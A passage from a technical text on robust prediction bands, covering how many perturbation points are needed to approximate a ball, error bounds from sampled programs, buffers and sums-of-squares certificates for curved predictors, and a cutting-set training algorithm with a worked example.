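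Campi and colleagues also tried the same five points with the four outer ones moved out to 3/2 of the radius. The largest residual is then 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.350, slightly more than necessary. If the line were flat, the true worst case would be 0.300, but the inflated points would still give 0.350, overstating the effect of the perturbation by half.

In general, the inflation needed can be found by comparing the largest effect a perturbation can have in each set. Over a Euclidean ball of radius r, this is r times the length of v. Over the 2D axis points at distance s from the centre, it is s times the largest entry of v in absolute value. The length of v is at most √D times that entry, with equality when all entries have the same absolute value. The convex hull of the axis points therefore contains the ball only if s ≥ r√D. At s = r√D, the axis points overstate the effect by a factor of √D when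 v lies along an axis, as it does for a flat line when the output is one of the perturbed coordinates.

The discs have D = 2 perturbed coordinates, and √2 is about 1.41, so the factor of 3/2 is enough. With three coordinates it would be too small, since √3 is about 1.73. With ten, the factor has to be about 3.16, so a flat band widens by about 3.16r on each side to guard against changes of length r.

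If the coordinates have different limits, so that A is an ellipsoid, one can choose points for a unit ball and then stretch them with the map that turns the ball into A. The fractions and inflation factors stay the same.

### Bounds from an inner and an outer set

Inflated points have a second use, because training with an inner set and again with an outer set shows how far the finite program can be from the exact one. Let J be the lowest value of the training objective. A linear band that meets its constraints on the hull of an outer set also meets them on A, and one that meets them on A also meets them on the hull of an inner set. Each step down relaxes the constraints and can only lower the minimum, so

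J(inner) ≤ J(A) ≤ J(outer).

We can solve a case with four training points by hand. Two points are at u = −1, with outputs −1.2 and −0.8, and two are at u = 1, with outputs 0.8 and 1.2. We use ρ = 4 and τ = 0.001. The line y = u leaves a residual of size 0.2 at every point. Changing its slope by a small amount t raises the largest residual by t, which outweighs any reduction elsewhere in the objective, so this line is the solution to all three programs. Their half-widths are 0.300, 0.341 and 0.350, and the slope penalty adds 0.001 to each objective. The two finite programs alone would bound the exact value between 0.301 and 0.351.

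The inner set's solution also gives an upper bound without a second training run. For its weights, the exact perturbation term r‖v‖ can exceed the term computed over the inner set. Widening the band by the difference makes it robust over all of A with the same slacks, so its objective is at least J(A). In the example, the difference is 0.141 − 0.100 = 0.041, and the widened band is the exact optimum. The inner set must contain the opposite of each of its points, so that the difference is the same for positive and negative residuals.

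When the exact term is too hard to compute, Gorissen and den Hertog recommend similar bounds for a trained model. The residual at any perturbation in A is a lower bound on the worst case, and any conservative reformulation gives an upper bound.

The inner band can miss some perturbations even when the bracket on the objective is narrow. In the example, the inner objective is only about 12 percent below the exact one, yet all four data points have perturbations that fall outside the inner band. An outer set avoids this for a linear model, but if Â contains points outside A, the risk analysis by Campi and colleagues gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk but no lower bound.

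### How many points a ball needs

When two coordinates are perturbed, a good set needs only a few points. If M points are spaced evenly on a circle of radius r, their convex hull is a regular polygon. The polygon is thinnest midway between neighbouring points, at an angle of π/M from each, so it contains a disc of radius r·cos(π/M). Four points therefore protect against perturbations up to 71 percent of r, eight points up to 92 percent, and 16 points up to 98 percent. Moving eight points outward by about 8 percent makes them an outer set, whose hull contains the whole disc of radius r.

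The number of points needed grows very quickly with the dimension. If the points of Â lie in a ball of radius r and their hull is to contain the concentric ball of radius 0.9r, then for every direction, some point must reach at least 0.9r along it. The angle between that point and the direction is therefore at most θ ≈ 26°, where cos θ = 0.9. This means that the M spherical caps of angular radius θ, each centered on the direction of one point, must cover the sphere.

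The area of a cap has a simple upper limit. A hemisphere built on the same rim has radius r·sin θ and bulges out further than the cap, so it has the larger area. That area is half of a full sphere's, scaled by (sin θ)^(D−1). Each cap thus covers at most a fraction ½(sin θ)^(D−1) of the sphere, and

M ≥ 2/(sin θ)^(D−1).

For 90 percent protection, sin θ is 0.436, so the bound is about 3,500 points for D = 10 and 14 million for D = 20. The bound is low because the hemisphere is larger than the cap. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) gives the exact area of a cap as an integral, and using that area raises the bound by a factor of three to five in these dimensions.

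| D | Axis points | Radius they protect | Minimum for 90%, simple bound | Minimum for 90%, exact cap area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 71% | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 45% | 56 | 138 |
| 10 | 20 | 32% | 3,500 | 12,500 |
| 20 | 40 | 22% | 14 million | 72 million |

Seven points are also enough for D = 2, since cos(π/7) is just over 0.9. For larger D, caps that cover a sphere always overlap, so the true number is higher than the value in the last column. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* bounds it from above with a packing argument. Suppose we add points to the sphere, each more than θ from all the others, until no more fit. Every direction is then within θ of a point. Caps of angular radius θ/2 around these points don't overlap, so their number is at most the area of the sphere divided by the area of one cap. For D = 10 this gives about 5.4 million, which is far above the lower bound.

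At D = 10, 500 data points with 12,500 perturbations each come to more than six million constraints.

Greater precision also requires more points. Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026), in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*, recall a classical result that, in a fixed dimension D, the number of points needed to approximate the unit ball to within a distance η is proportional to η^(−(D−1)/2). Halving the unprotected part of the radius therefore takes about 1.4 times as many points when D = 2 and about 23 times as many when D = 10.

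#### Sets of moderate size

Even if 90 percent is not achievable, a small set is worth choosing well. The set must have at least D + 1 points, because the hull of fewer points is flat and leaves some direction unprotected. A regular simplex (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional versions) has exactly D + 1 vertices but protects only 1/D of the radius. For D = 10, its 11 vertices protect 10 percent of the radius, while the 20 axis points protect 32 percent.

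The corners of a cube that just fits inside the ball are a poor choice by themselves. For D = 10, there are 1,024 of them, and like the axis points, they protect only 1/√D of the radius, or 32 percent. But the corners are weakest along the axes and the axis points are weakest along the diagonals, so combining the two sets protects more. For v of length 1, the axis points reach r times the largest absolute entry of v, and the corners reach r/√D times the sum of the absolute entries. The largest absolute entry times the sum is at least the sum of squares, which is 1. The product of the two reaches is therefore at least r²/√D, so the larger one is at least r/D^(1/4) in every direction. With both sets, 1,044 points protect at least 56 percent of the radius for D = 10. For D = 4, 24 points protect 71 percent, as much as four points do on a circle.

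In very high dimensions, no set of manageable size approximates a ball closely. Gorodzha and colleagues cite a theorem by Ball about sets of M points that contain the opposite of each point. If the hull of such a set contains a ball, the smallest ball around the hull has a radius at least √(D/(2 ln M)) times as large. With D = 100 and M = 1,000, this factor is 2.7. An inner set of this size therefore protects at most 37 percent of the radius, and an outer set overstates the effect of the perturbation by a factor of at least 2.7 for some v. Protecting 90 percent would take more than 10^17 points.

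The main theorem of Gorodzha and colleagues seems more hopeful, but it controls only the error in volume, which counts both the parts of the ball outside the hull and the parts of the hull outside the ball. If the points may lie outside the ball, the number needed for a fixed relative error grows only like the exponential of √D. The points in their construction lie at a distance of order D^(1/4) from the centre, on long spikes that contain little volume. A linear band whose v points along a spike would be much too wide, and a small error in volume doesn't rule this out because the solver can choose any v.

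These results concern a ball, which is symmetric, but a region can be lopsided, for instance if a sensor drifts mostly in one direction. For symmetric regions, M points always achieve a factor of order √(D/ln M), apart from logarithmic terms. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (2026) proves that some non-symmetric regions, even with their centre of mass at the origin, force a factor of order D/ln M for the best possible points, so they need far more points. The advice to use axis points and their opposites is therefore less reliable when the possible errors are not symmetric around zero.

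### Random perturbations

Drawing the perturbations at random is easy in any dimension and doesn't require any geometry, but it doesn't guarantee that the set protects much of the radius.

A set of 1,000 perturbations of length r, drawn in random directions in 100 dimensions, is unlikely to contain one close to the adversary's worst case along a vector v that does not depend on the draw. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical component in 100 dimensions is about 0.1. The component of a random direction along v is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 1,000 perturbations therefore reaches only about 0.32r along v, while the adversary can reach r. Reaching 0.9r would take a draw nine standard deviations above the mean.

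Rajput and colleagues proved an early version of this result for classifiers. They asked how much margin augmentation secures, where the margin is the distance from the original data to the boundary between the two classes. They considered the least favourable linear classifier that separates all the original and augmented points. If all the added copies lie at a random direction and distance r from their originals, then with probability 1 − δ, the margin is at most

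r√((2 ln M′ + 2 ln(1/δ))/D),

where M′ is the number of added points for the whole data set. For 1,000 added points in 100 dimensions, this is 0.45r at 95 percent confidence. A margin close to r would take a number of copies exponential in D.

They also bound the margin from below. If the number M of random points around a data point is a large enough multiple of the dimension D, the convex hull of those points contains a ball of radius r√(ln(M/D)/(8D)), except with probability e^(−D). The theorem doesn't specify the multiple. If 10 is enough, 1,000 points in 100 dimensions are guaranteed, with the same exception, to protect about 5 percent of the radius r in every direction.

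The gap between 5 and 32 percent matters because training chooses v after the perturbations are drawn. The solver lowers the objective partly by choosing weights whose worst perturbation is missing from the sample. Protection along a v fixed in advance is therefore an optimistic estimate of the trained band's protection.

Rajput and colleagues avoid needing exponentially many perturbations by making them longer than the margin they want. A random change of length R moves a point across a fixed boundary by much less than R, so the classes usually remain separable even when R is several times the best possible margin. When R is of order √(D/ln M) times the best possible margin, about D² copies of each data point are enough to achieve a constant fraction of that margin. A regression band has no classes to keep apart and can always be widened, so the drawback of longer perturbations is a wider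 band. In the example with 100 dimensions, tripling the length of the random changes would bring their reach along a fixed v to about r.

In the same paper, Rajput and colleagues show that every data point may need its own perturbed copies. They place the points of one class along a steep parabola, so that the tangent at each point passes far from all the others. If any point has no copy, its tangent is a valid classifier with zero margin at that point.

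### The gap between sampled and robust optima

Theory also bounds how far the finite objective can be from the exact one when the perturbations are sampled at random. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) studies convex programs with infinitely many constraints, of which the solver enforces a random sample. The sampled program has fewer constraints, so its optimum is never above the robust one. The paper bounds the gap between the two optima in three steps.

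1. With enough samples, the solution violates its constraints on at most a fraction p of all perturbations, with confidence 1 − β. This is an older theorem, and the required number grows with the number of unknowns in the program.
2. A solution that fails on so few perturbations cannot fail by much. Suppose every ball of radius t around a point of A has probability greater than p. Then some perturbation within t of the worst one meets its constraint, and the violation at the worst one is at most t times the rate at which the constraint can change. For the linear band, that rate is the length of v.
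3. Relaxing all constraints by a small amount lowers the optimum by at most a constant times that amount. For the band the constant is 1, because widening the band by the same amount makes up for the relaxation.

The gap for the band is therefore at most t times the largest length of v that the user allows.

The required number of samples is large because each slack is an unknown. A linear band with nine inputs and 500 data points has 512 unknowns, including one that represents the squared weights. For p = 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, the first step takes about 57,000 perturbations. Wang and Jungers (2022), in *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach*, skip that step. They use the fact that at most n perturbations determine the optimum of a convex program with n unknowns, and require only that the sample contain a point close to each of them. With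 M samples, the failure probability is then at most n(1 − p)^M, so about 1,100 perturbations give the same guarantee.

Both methods need far more perturbations as the dimension D grows. If the perturbations are spread evenly over a ball with D = 10, a ball one tenth as wide holds at most 1/10^10 of the volume. Setting t = r/10 therefore takes more than 100 billion samples, even with the better bound. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the number grows as the desired accuracy to the power −D and consider this inherent to the approach.

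The general bound can be quite loose. The test problem is to find the point of the unit disc with the largest sum of coordinates, where infinitely many tangent lines describe the disc. The largest sum is √2, or about 1.414. With 60 random tangents and 95 percent confidence, the general bound on the error is 0.68. A formula that uses the shape of the disc lowers the bound to 0.042.

Wang and Jungers give an example equivalent to a small band predictor, with one data point and perturbations on the unit circle. It minimizes the half-width of a band with a fixed slope of size 1 and a free offset. The exact half-width is √2. With 100 random perturbations, the older theorem bounds the shortfall from this value at 0.0145 with 99 percent confidence. Wang and Jungers present the example as favoring their own method, but its formula gives a looser bound of 0.019 at these settings. With 100 evenly spaced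 points, the shortfall is certain to be at most 0.0007, so there is no reason to sample at random in two dimensions.

A small objective gap is again weak evidence of feasibility. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that if the worst perturbations have probability zero under the sampling distribution, the sampled solution almost surely violates at least one constraint in the full set. This condition holds for a linear band and a ball of perturbations, because each data point has a single worst perturbation and a continuous distribution has zero probability of drawing it exactly. However many perturbations one draws, any data point that only just fits in the sampled band has a change in A that moves it outside.

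Knowing roughly where v will point helps more than drawing a large sample. Rajput and colleagues prove that if the best boundary is known in advance, D + 1 well-placed points are enough to secure the best possible margin. For regression, an ordinary fit provides a first guess at v, and one can supplement the axis points with two perturbations of length r along that guess, one in each direction. If the final v is within 20 degrees of the guess, these two points alone achieve at least 94 percent of the worst perturbation's effect, in any number of dimensions. The axis points remain useful because the two added points give no protection in directions perpendicular to the guess, and training could shift the weights toward those directions.

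## Guarding the gaps between points for curved predictors

The convex-hull guarantee for linear bands does not extend to curved predictors. A curved predictor's absolute residual is generally not convex in the input change, so it can be larger between two chosen points than at either of them.

### A curve that passes at every chosen point

Suppose a data point has u = 0 and y = 0, and its input can change by up to 0.3 in either direction. Let the finite set contain the changes −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and let the predictor be f(u) = 20u³ − 1.8u with offset 0. The predictor is zero at all three inputs, so even a very narrow band satisfies every training constraint. But the residual reaches a size of 0.208 at inputs of −0.173 and 0.173, and a band of half-width 0.1 fails over about 70 percent of the allowed interval.

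### Adding a buffer to each constraint

The repair takes three steps:

1. Cover the allowed input changes with balls of radius h around the chosen points, so that every allowed change is within h of some δⱼ.
2. Bound how far the predictor can move within such a ball. If f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, the bound is Lh.
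3. Add this bound to each constraint as a buffer:

|yᵢ − f(uᵢ + δⱼ) − b| + Lh − γ ≤ ξᵢ for every i and j.

For any allowed change δ, the residual differs from the residual at the nearest δⱼ by at most Lh, so the residual at δ is at most γ + ξᵢ.

The instrument example is a best case for the buffer, which adds exactly the width that was missing. With errors of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the largest miss was 1.3, but the band needed a half-width of 1.45, a difference of 0.15. The slope is 1.5 and the covering radius is 0.1, so the buffer is their product, 0.15.

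For the cubic, the buffer is larger than necessary. The curve is steepest at the ends of the interval, where its slope is 3.6, and the covering radius is 0.15. The buffered constraints therefore require a half-width of 0.54, although 0.208 would be enough. With seven points spaced 0.1 apart, the largest residual at a chosen point is 0.2 and the buffer is 0.18, so the required half-width is 0.38.

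A buffer also changes where the points should go. For a straight line without a buffer, the outer points belong at the ends of the interval. With a buffer, the points −0.2, 0 and 0.2 are better than −0.3, 0 and 0.3 because they lower h from 0.15 to 0.1.

As before, the points cover only input changes, and each constraint includes an allowance for output changes. If A is a Euclidean ball over inputs and output together, this allowance is the largest output change possible anywhere in the small ball around δⱼ, which is at most √(r² − max(0, ‖δⱼ‖ − h)²). Using the allowance at δⱼ itself would leave part of A unguarded, because a slightly smaller input change allows a larger output change.

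L depends on the curve, which isn't known before training. Fixing L in advance isn't enough by itself, because limiting the slope at every input adds another infinite family of constraints. For a polynomial with coefficients cₖ and inputs between −R and R, the sum of k|cₖ|R^(k−1) over k ≥ 1 is an upper bound on the slope that can be used instead. This bound is convex in the coefficients, so a solver can handle it, but it ignores cancellation between terms. For the cubic it gives 7.2, twice the true value.

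### The buffer for a kernel model

A kernel model supplies its own bound. Its value f(u) is the inner product of f with φ(u), the point in feature space that represents u, so

f(u) − f(u′) = ⟨f, φ(u) − φ(u′)⟩.

An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

|f(u) − f(u′)| ≤ ‖f‖·‖φ(u) − φ(u′)‖.

The second factor depends only on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the earlier conversion from input distance to feature-space distance shows that its largest value within distance h is η = √(2 − 2exp(−h²/σ²)). The buffer is η‖f‖, or about 0.035‖f‖ for σ = 2 and h = 0.05. For small h, η is close to √2·h/σ, so halving the covering radius h roughly halves the buffer. Rougher kernels need a larger buffer. With the exponential kernel, exp(−‖u − u′‖/σ), the same σ and h give a buffer of 0.22‖f‖, and halving h only divides it by about 1.4.

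Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, use this buffer for constraints on the shape of a curve. For the band predictor with only the inputs changing, the constraint becomes

|yᵢ − f(uᵢ + δⱼ) − b| + η‖f‖ − γ ≤ ξᵢ,

which is a second-order cone constraint in the kernel coefficients. With a single chosen point at the centre, h equals r and this is the feature-space constraint from earlier. Adding points shrinks the balls and so reduces the conservatism.

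If all data points share one h, the buffer can move into the objective as a penalty η‖f‖, as the norm term did for a linear band (again provided that ρ exceeds 1/N). A coarse cover therefore makes the curve flatter, the band wider, or both. One can also train without the buffer and widen the finished band by η‖f‖. This gives the same guarantee, but the objective is never lower than with buffered training and is usually higher.

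The norm ‖f‖ depends on the whole curve, so a feature in one place enlarges the buffer everywhere. Ten Gaussian bumps of height 1, far apart, have a combined norm of √10 ≈ 3.16. The buffer for h = 0.05 is then 0.11, although an input change of 0.05 moves the prediction by at most about 0.021.

### A smaller buffer from curvature

The buffer Lh allows for the curve climbing at its steepest all the way from the nearest chosen point. A smooth curve is more constrained when there are chosen points on both sides. If its second derivative is at most B in size, then between two inputs 2h apart it stays within Bh²/2 of the straight line joining its end values. The residual in between therefore exceeds the larger end residual by at most Bh²/2, so Bh²/2 can replace Lh as the buffer, provided the chosen inputs include both ends of the allowed interval.

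For the cubic, B is 36. With seven points, the curvature buffer is 0.045 and the required half-width falls from 0.38 to 0.245, which is fairly close to the true value of 0.208.

For kernels, B comes from a version of the same inequality that Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó use for derivatives. With one input and a Gaussian kernel, the second derivative is at most √12·‖f‖/σ², or 0.87‖f‖ when σ = 2. The table compares the two buffers for input changes of up to 0.05. The distance buffer uses evenly spread ball centres, and the curvature buffer uses evenly spaced inputs that include both ends of the interval.

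| Inputs per data point | Size of kernel matrix | Distance buffer | Curvature buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 0.035‖f‖ | Not available |
| 2 | 4× | 0.018‖f‖ | 0.0011‖f‖ |
| 3 | 9× | 0.012‖f‖ | 0.0003‖f‖ |
| 5 | 25× | 0.007‖f‖ | 0.00007‖f‖ |

The distance buffer would need 33 inputs per data point to match what the curvature buffer achieves with two. When the input has several dimensions, the curvature argument applies to small simplexes that together cover the region, and h becomes the radius of the sphere through a simplex's corners.

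If A is a disc, each chosen input also needs the largest output allowance in the intervals next to it. For inputs at −r, −r/2, 0, r/2 and r, this allowance is 0.87r at the two ends and r at the other three.

In the synthetic example of Campi and colleagues, the robust band with ρ = 4 contained all five chosen points of every disc, yet 7 of the 500 discs still extended beyond it. Bending between the chosen inputs is almost certainly not the cause. Even for a straight line, the worst residual over a disc of radius 0.05 can exceed the worst at the five points by up to 0.02, because the points miss the diagonals. For bending to add as much, the second derivative would have to be about 66, and ‖f‖ at least 76. At their τ of 0.001, the slope penalty alone would be 5.8, compared with a half-width of 0.43. Gaps between points matter more when σ is small compared with the spacing, or when the region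 is large.

### What shape-constrained regression adds

A shape constraint might require that a curve never decreases, or that the estimated 90th percentile never falls below the 70th. It applies to the curve itself at every input in some range, and involves no adversary or perturbed data points. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó write such constraints as c + Df(u) ≥ 0 for all u in a closed and bounded set, where Df is f itself or a combination of its derivatives. They cover the set with balls and require c + Df ≥ η‖f‖ at the centres, with η computed for the chosen D.

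Every solution of the buffered program satisfies the constraint on the whole set. Enforcing the constraint at the same points without a buffer is a relaxation, so the two finite programs bracket the exact optimum. If the objective is strongly convex in f with constant μ (it curves upward at least as fast as μ‖f‖²/2), the buffered solution is also close to the exact one. Their distance in norm is at most

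√(2 × (buffered optimum − unbuffered optimum)/μ).

The user can calculate this bound because both optima come from programs that a computer can solve. A second bound replaces the difference with a multiple of η, so the user can predict how refining the cover helps, but it depends on the exact solution, which is unknown.

The band predictor fits this form with D as the identity. Each data point contributes one constraint for each edge of the band, over its own small set uᵢ + A, and γ, b and ξᵢ make up the constant c. When only the inputs change and the chosen points lie in A, the bracket becomes

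J(unbuffered) ≤ J(A) ≤ J(buffered) ≤ J(A) + η‖f̄‖,

where f̄ is the exact solution. The last inequality holds because widening the exact band by η‖f̄‖ satisfies the buffered constraints. Buffers thus provide for curved predictors the upper bound that an outer set provides for linear ones.

The bound on the curve is less useful here. Only the term τ‖f‖² makes the band's objective strongly convex in f, so μ = 2τ and the bound is √(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the two objectives. With τ = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 allows the curves to differ by as much as 3.2 in norm. Guaranteeing that they agree to within 0.1 at every input would require a gap of at most 0.00001.

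Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó estimated five quantile curves at once on nine standard data sets and required that the curves never cross within the range of the data. They compared their method with one that only penalizes crossing, using twenty random splits into training and test data. Their method had the lower average test loss on four data sets and the higher on five, and no difference exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations. They used fewer than 100 extra points, and each run took less than a minute. The guarantee therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, at least with one to three inputs. But the test loss measures ordinary prediction, so the experiments don't show how buffering would affect the width of a band.

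In another experiment, with 30 noisy observations of a parabola, increasing the number of points brought the buffered and unbuffered optima together from both sides. In an experiment on household data relating food spending to income, some estimated curves crossed just outside the covered range. A buffered band has the same limitation because its guarantee holds only within A.

Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2021), in *Handling Hard Affine SDP Shape Constraints in RKHSs*, extend the method to constraints on matrices of derivatives and apply it to a robot arm with six inputs. They also steer a simulated underwater vehicle around obstacles, where enforcing constraints only at separate moments would not guarantee a safe path between them. Their adaptive version starts with a coarse cover and splits only the balls whose constraints are tight at the current solution.

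### Sums of squares

Another way to guard the gaps is to prove that a function is never negative by writing it in terms of squares. In the cubic example, the distance between the curve and the upper edge of a band of half-width 0.208 is

0.208 − 20δ³ + 1.8δ = 20(δ + 0.173)²(0.346 − δ),

up to rounding. The square can't be negative, and the last factor is positive for every δ up to 0.3. The curve therefore stays below the upper edge throughout the interval, and by symmetry it stays above the lower edge. The proof uses no chosen points and no buffer, and it gives the exact half-width.

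Treating the coefficients of the squares as unknowns during training gives a semidefinite program. This reformulation is exact for polynomials in one input. With several inputs, squares of a given degree are not exact in general, as *Infinite-Dimensional Sums-of-Squares for Optimal Control* (2021) notes, but any proof found this way is still valid. *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2020) uses such proofs to enforce convexity or slope limits over a box. Both problems are hard to solve exactly from degree three upward.

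Kernel sum-of-squares methods apply the idea in feature space. Let g(δ) be the distance from the perturbed point to one edge of the band, including slack. The method sets g(δ) = ⟨φ(δ), Qφ(δ)⟩, where Q is positive semidefinite, so the right-hand side is never negative. Requiring this equality for every δ would bring back infinitely many constraints, so the usual approach, described in *Theory and applications of the Sum-Of-Squares technique* (2023), enforces it at sampled points and penalizes the trace of Q to avoid overfitting. *Learning PSD-valued functions using kernel sums-of-squares* (2021) notes that the program stays convex when the objective is convex and g is linear in the unknowns, as it is for the band.

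These methods converge faster on smooth problems because the two sides of the equality agree at the samples, and a smooth difference between them stays small between closely spaced samples. In Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó's comparison for d inputs, their own error bound shrinks like M^(−1/d), while the kernel sum-of-squares bound shrinks like M^(−s/d), where s measures smoothness and must exceed d/2. But the constant in the faster bound is exponential in d, and the constraints are guaranteed to hold only in the limit of infinitely many samples. *KSOS-BO* (2026) accordingly describes its sampled program as an approximation, not a formal certificate. *Non-Convex Optimization with Certificates and Fast Rates Through Kernel Sums of Squares* (2022) obtains certificates after solving, with experiments in one and two dimensions.

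The gap disappears if the model itself is a kernel sum of squares, because such a model is nonnegative at every input by construction. *Scalable and adaptive prediction bands with kernel sum-of-squares* (2025) builds prediction bands from these functions. Nonnegativity doesn't ensure, however, that the band contains every perturbed copy of a data point.

The sampled method would also take a lot of computation for a robust band. With 500 data points, it needs a matrix Q for each point at each of the band's two edges, or 1,000 matrices in total. These add 15,000 unknowns to the program with five samples per data point, and about 1.3 million with 50. Buffers are the better choice for a kernel band when a guarantee at finite M matters.

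### The growth of the kernel matrix

In the kernel program of Campi and colleagues, every perturbed copy has its own coefficient. Their 500 data points with five copies each give 2,500 coefficients, and the kernel matrix has 6.25 million entries, 25 times the 250,000 it would have without the copies. According to Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, the worst-case time per solver iteration grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so each iteration would take about 125 times as long, though the growth they measured was slower. With 100 copies per data point, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 20 gigabytes in double precision.

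Some of this growth is avoidable because the kernel compares only inputs, and the centre, top and bottom of each disc have the same input. The 2,500 copies therefore have only 1,500 distinct inputs, so 1,500 coefficients can represent the same curve, with a matrix 9 times the original size.

One can also keep only the 500 coefficients of the original inputs and still enforce the constraints at all the copies. The buffer is valid for any f in the feature space, so the guarantee still holds, although the optimum may be somewhat worse.

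With one or two input variables, neighbouring data points can share cover points. Suppose the inputs span 10 units and may change by up to 0.05. A single grid of 500 points, spaced 0.02 apart, covers every region with h = 0.01, and each data point needs constraints at only about six of them. Separate covers for each data point with the same h would use 2,500 points. However, some points in the shared grid fall up to 0.01 outside a data point's region, which makes the band slightly more conservative.

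None of these savings changes how the number of cover points grows with dimension. Covering a ball of radius r takes at least 2^d balls of radius r/2, where d is the number of inputs in which the model is curved. For d = 10, halving the buffer that a single point at the centre would need takes at least 1,024 cover points per data point.

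## Adding perturbations during training

A fixed set of perturbations has to work for every direction the weights might take, although training ends with only one weight vector. The alternative is to choose perturbations during training: train on a few, search A for the perturbation that most violates the resulting band, add it, and train again. Blankenship and Falk described this scheme in 1976 for optimization problems with infinitely many constraints. Mutapcic and Boyd applied it to robust convex optimization in 2009, calling it the "cutting-set method". It and its close variants are also called cutting-plane methods and exchange methods.

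### The algorithm

1. Start with a small set Â, such as zero alone, and choose a tolerance κ.
2. Solve the finite program. If Â lies inside A, the optimal value is a lower bound on J(A), the optimum for the full region.
3. For each data point, search A for the perturbation with the largest absolute residual, and compute the violation Vᵢ = Rᵢ(w, b) − γ − ξᵢ.
4. Let V be the largest violation. Widening the band by V satisfies every constraint, so the objective plus V is an upper bound on J(A). Keep the lowest upper bound found so far. If V is zero or negative, the current band is already optimal for the full region.
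5. If the two bounds differ by at most κ, return the widened band that gave the best upper bound. Otherwise, add the worst perturbation of every data point with a positive violation and go back to step 2.

Each perturbation needs to be added only to the constraints of its own data point, which keeps the program small. In the synthetic example of Campi and colleagues, 24 of the 500 discs extended beyond the band after ordinary training with ρ = 4. The first round would add 24 constraints to the original 500, whereas the fixed five-point set has 2,500 from the start. Later rounds would add more, but only for data points near the edge of the band.

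### A small example

As an example, we use two data points, (−0.3, −0.6) and (0.3, 0.6), and a disc of radius 0.5 for A. The radius is large compared with the inputs so that robust training has to change the slope. We set ρ = 4, which rules out slack, and τ = 0. By symmetry, the best offset is zero, so for a slope w, both residuals have size |0.6 − 0.3w|. The exact formula for the ball gives a worst-case residual of |0.6 − 0.3w| + 0.5√(1 + w²). Its minimum is 1, at w = 0.75, and we can check how quickly the algorithm gets there without the formula.

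With Â = {0}, the solver returns the line through both points, which has slope 2 and half-width 0. The search finds that moving (0.3, 0.6) by (−0.447, 0.224) produces a residual of 1.118. The true optimum therefore lies between 0 and 1.118.

In round 1, we add this perturbation and its opposite for both points. The new solution has slope −0.5 and half-width 0.75. The line is parallel to the added perturbation, so moving a point by that perturbation doesn't change its residual. But a perpendicular perturbation, (0.224, 0.447), gives a residual of 1.309. The band is worse than the first over the full disc, although the lower bound has improved.

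Adding the new perturbation and its opposite in round 2 moves the slope to 0.33, with a half-width of 0.873 and a worst residual of 1.027. The table includes two more rounds.

| Round | Perturbations in Â | Slope | Half-width (lower bound) | Worst residual over A | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.750 | 1.309 | 1.118 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.873 | 1.027 | 1.027 |
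| 3 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.951 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.993 | 1.005 | 1.002 |

With κ = 0.01, the algorithm stops after round 4 and returns the line from round 3 with a half-width of 1.002. The half-width is nearly correct, but the slope is 0.87 instead of 0.75 because the worst-case residual is nearly flat around its minimum.

Starting instead with the four axis points avoids the detour through negative slopes, and a single round brings the bounds to 0.976 and 1.007. The six perturbations then give the same lower bound as eight evenly spaced ones. This saving is minor in two dimensions but can be much larger when D = 10, where a fixed set needs at least 12,500 points to protect 90 percent of the radius in every direction. The algorithm can use far fewer because it adds only points that matter for weights the solver has tried.

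### What convergence requires

*Global and Robust Optimisation for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (Marousi and Charitopoulos, 2025) lists the main conditions. The unknowns must lie in a bounded region, the constraints must be Lipschitz continuous in the unknowns, and the search must find the exact worst case.

The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, by a packing argument. Whenever a solution violates a constraint by more than κ, the algorithm adds that constraint, and every later solution satisfies it. If the constraint's value changes by at most L times the distance between two solutions, each later solution must be more than κ/L away from the violating one. All the solutions before the last are therefore at least that far apart, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many of them. For n unknowns in a ball of radius Q, the limit is (1 + 2QL/κ)ⁿ.

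This limit is far too high to predict how many rounds the algorithm will need. In the example, with three unknowns (w, b and γ) within distance 3 of the origin, the limit is more than 900 million rounds, but the algorithm needed four. Gorissen and den Hertog report that Bienstock and Özbay needed about four rounds on average for an inventory problem, even with 150 time periods. Gorissen and den Hertog's own examples often took more, but never enough to add every possible constraint.

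The packing argument holds without convexity, but the lower bound requires a global optimum in step 2. An ordinary solver finds one for the linear and kernel bands because their training programs are convex. Neural network training isn't convex, so a solver isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum.

#### Dropping old perturbations

The set grows with every round, and some of its perturbations stop affecting the solution. After round 4 of the example, only the last two pairs still affect it. Removing the others would leave the solution unchanged, because a constraint that isn't tight has no effect on the optimum of a convex program. Exchange methods remove such perturbations to keep the program small.

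Dropping too many perturbations can prevent convergence. Suppose we had kept only zero and the newest pair. After the line with slope −0.5, the only remaining pair would be ±(0.224, 0.447), which is parallel to the line with slope 2. The solver would then return to slope 2 and half-width 0, and the search would find the first perturbation again. The slope would alternate between 2 and −0.5 forever.

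### What each kind of search certifies

The upper bound in step 4 is only as reliable as the search in step 3, and an exact search makes the stopping test valid. For a linear band, an exact search takes one evaluation of a formula, but the exact form can then be used for training too. The algorithm is more useful when a single search is practical but an exact reformulation is not, as with a kernel band in one or two inputs or a linear model with several outputs.

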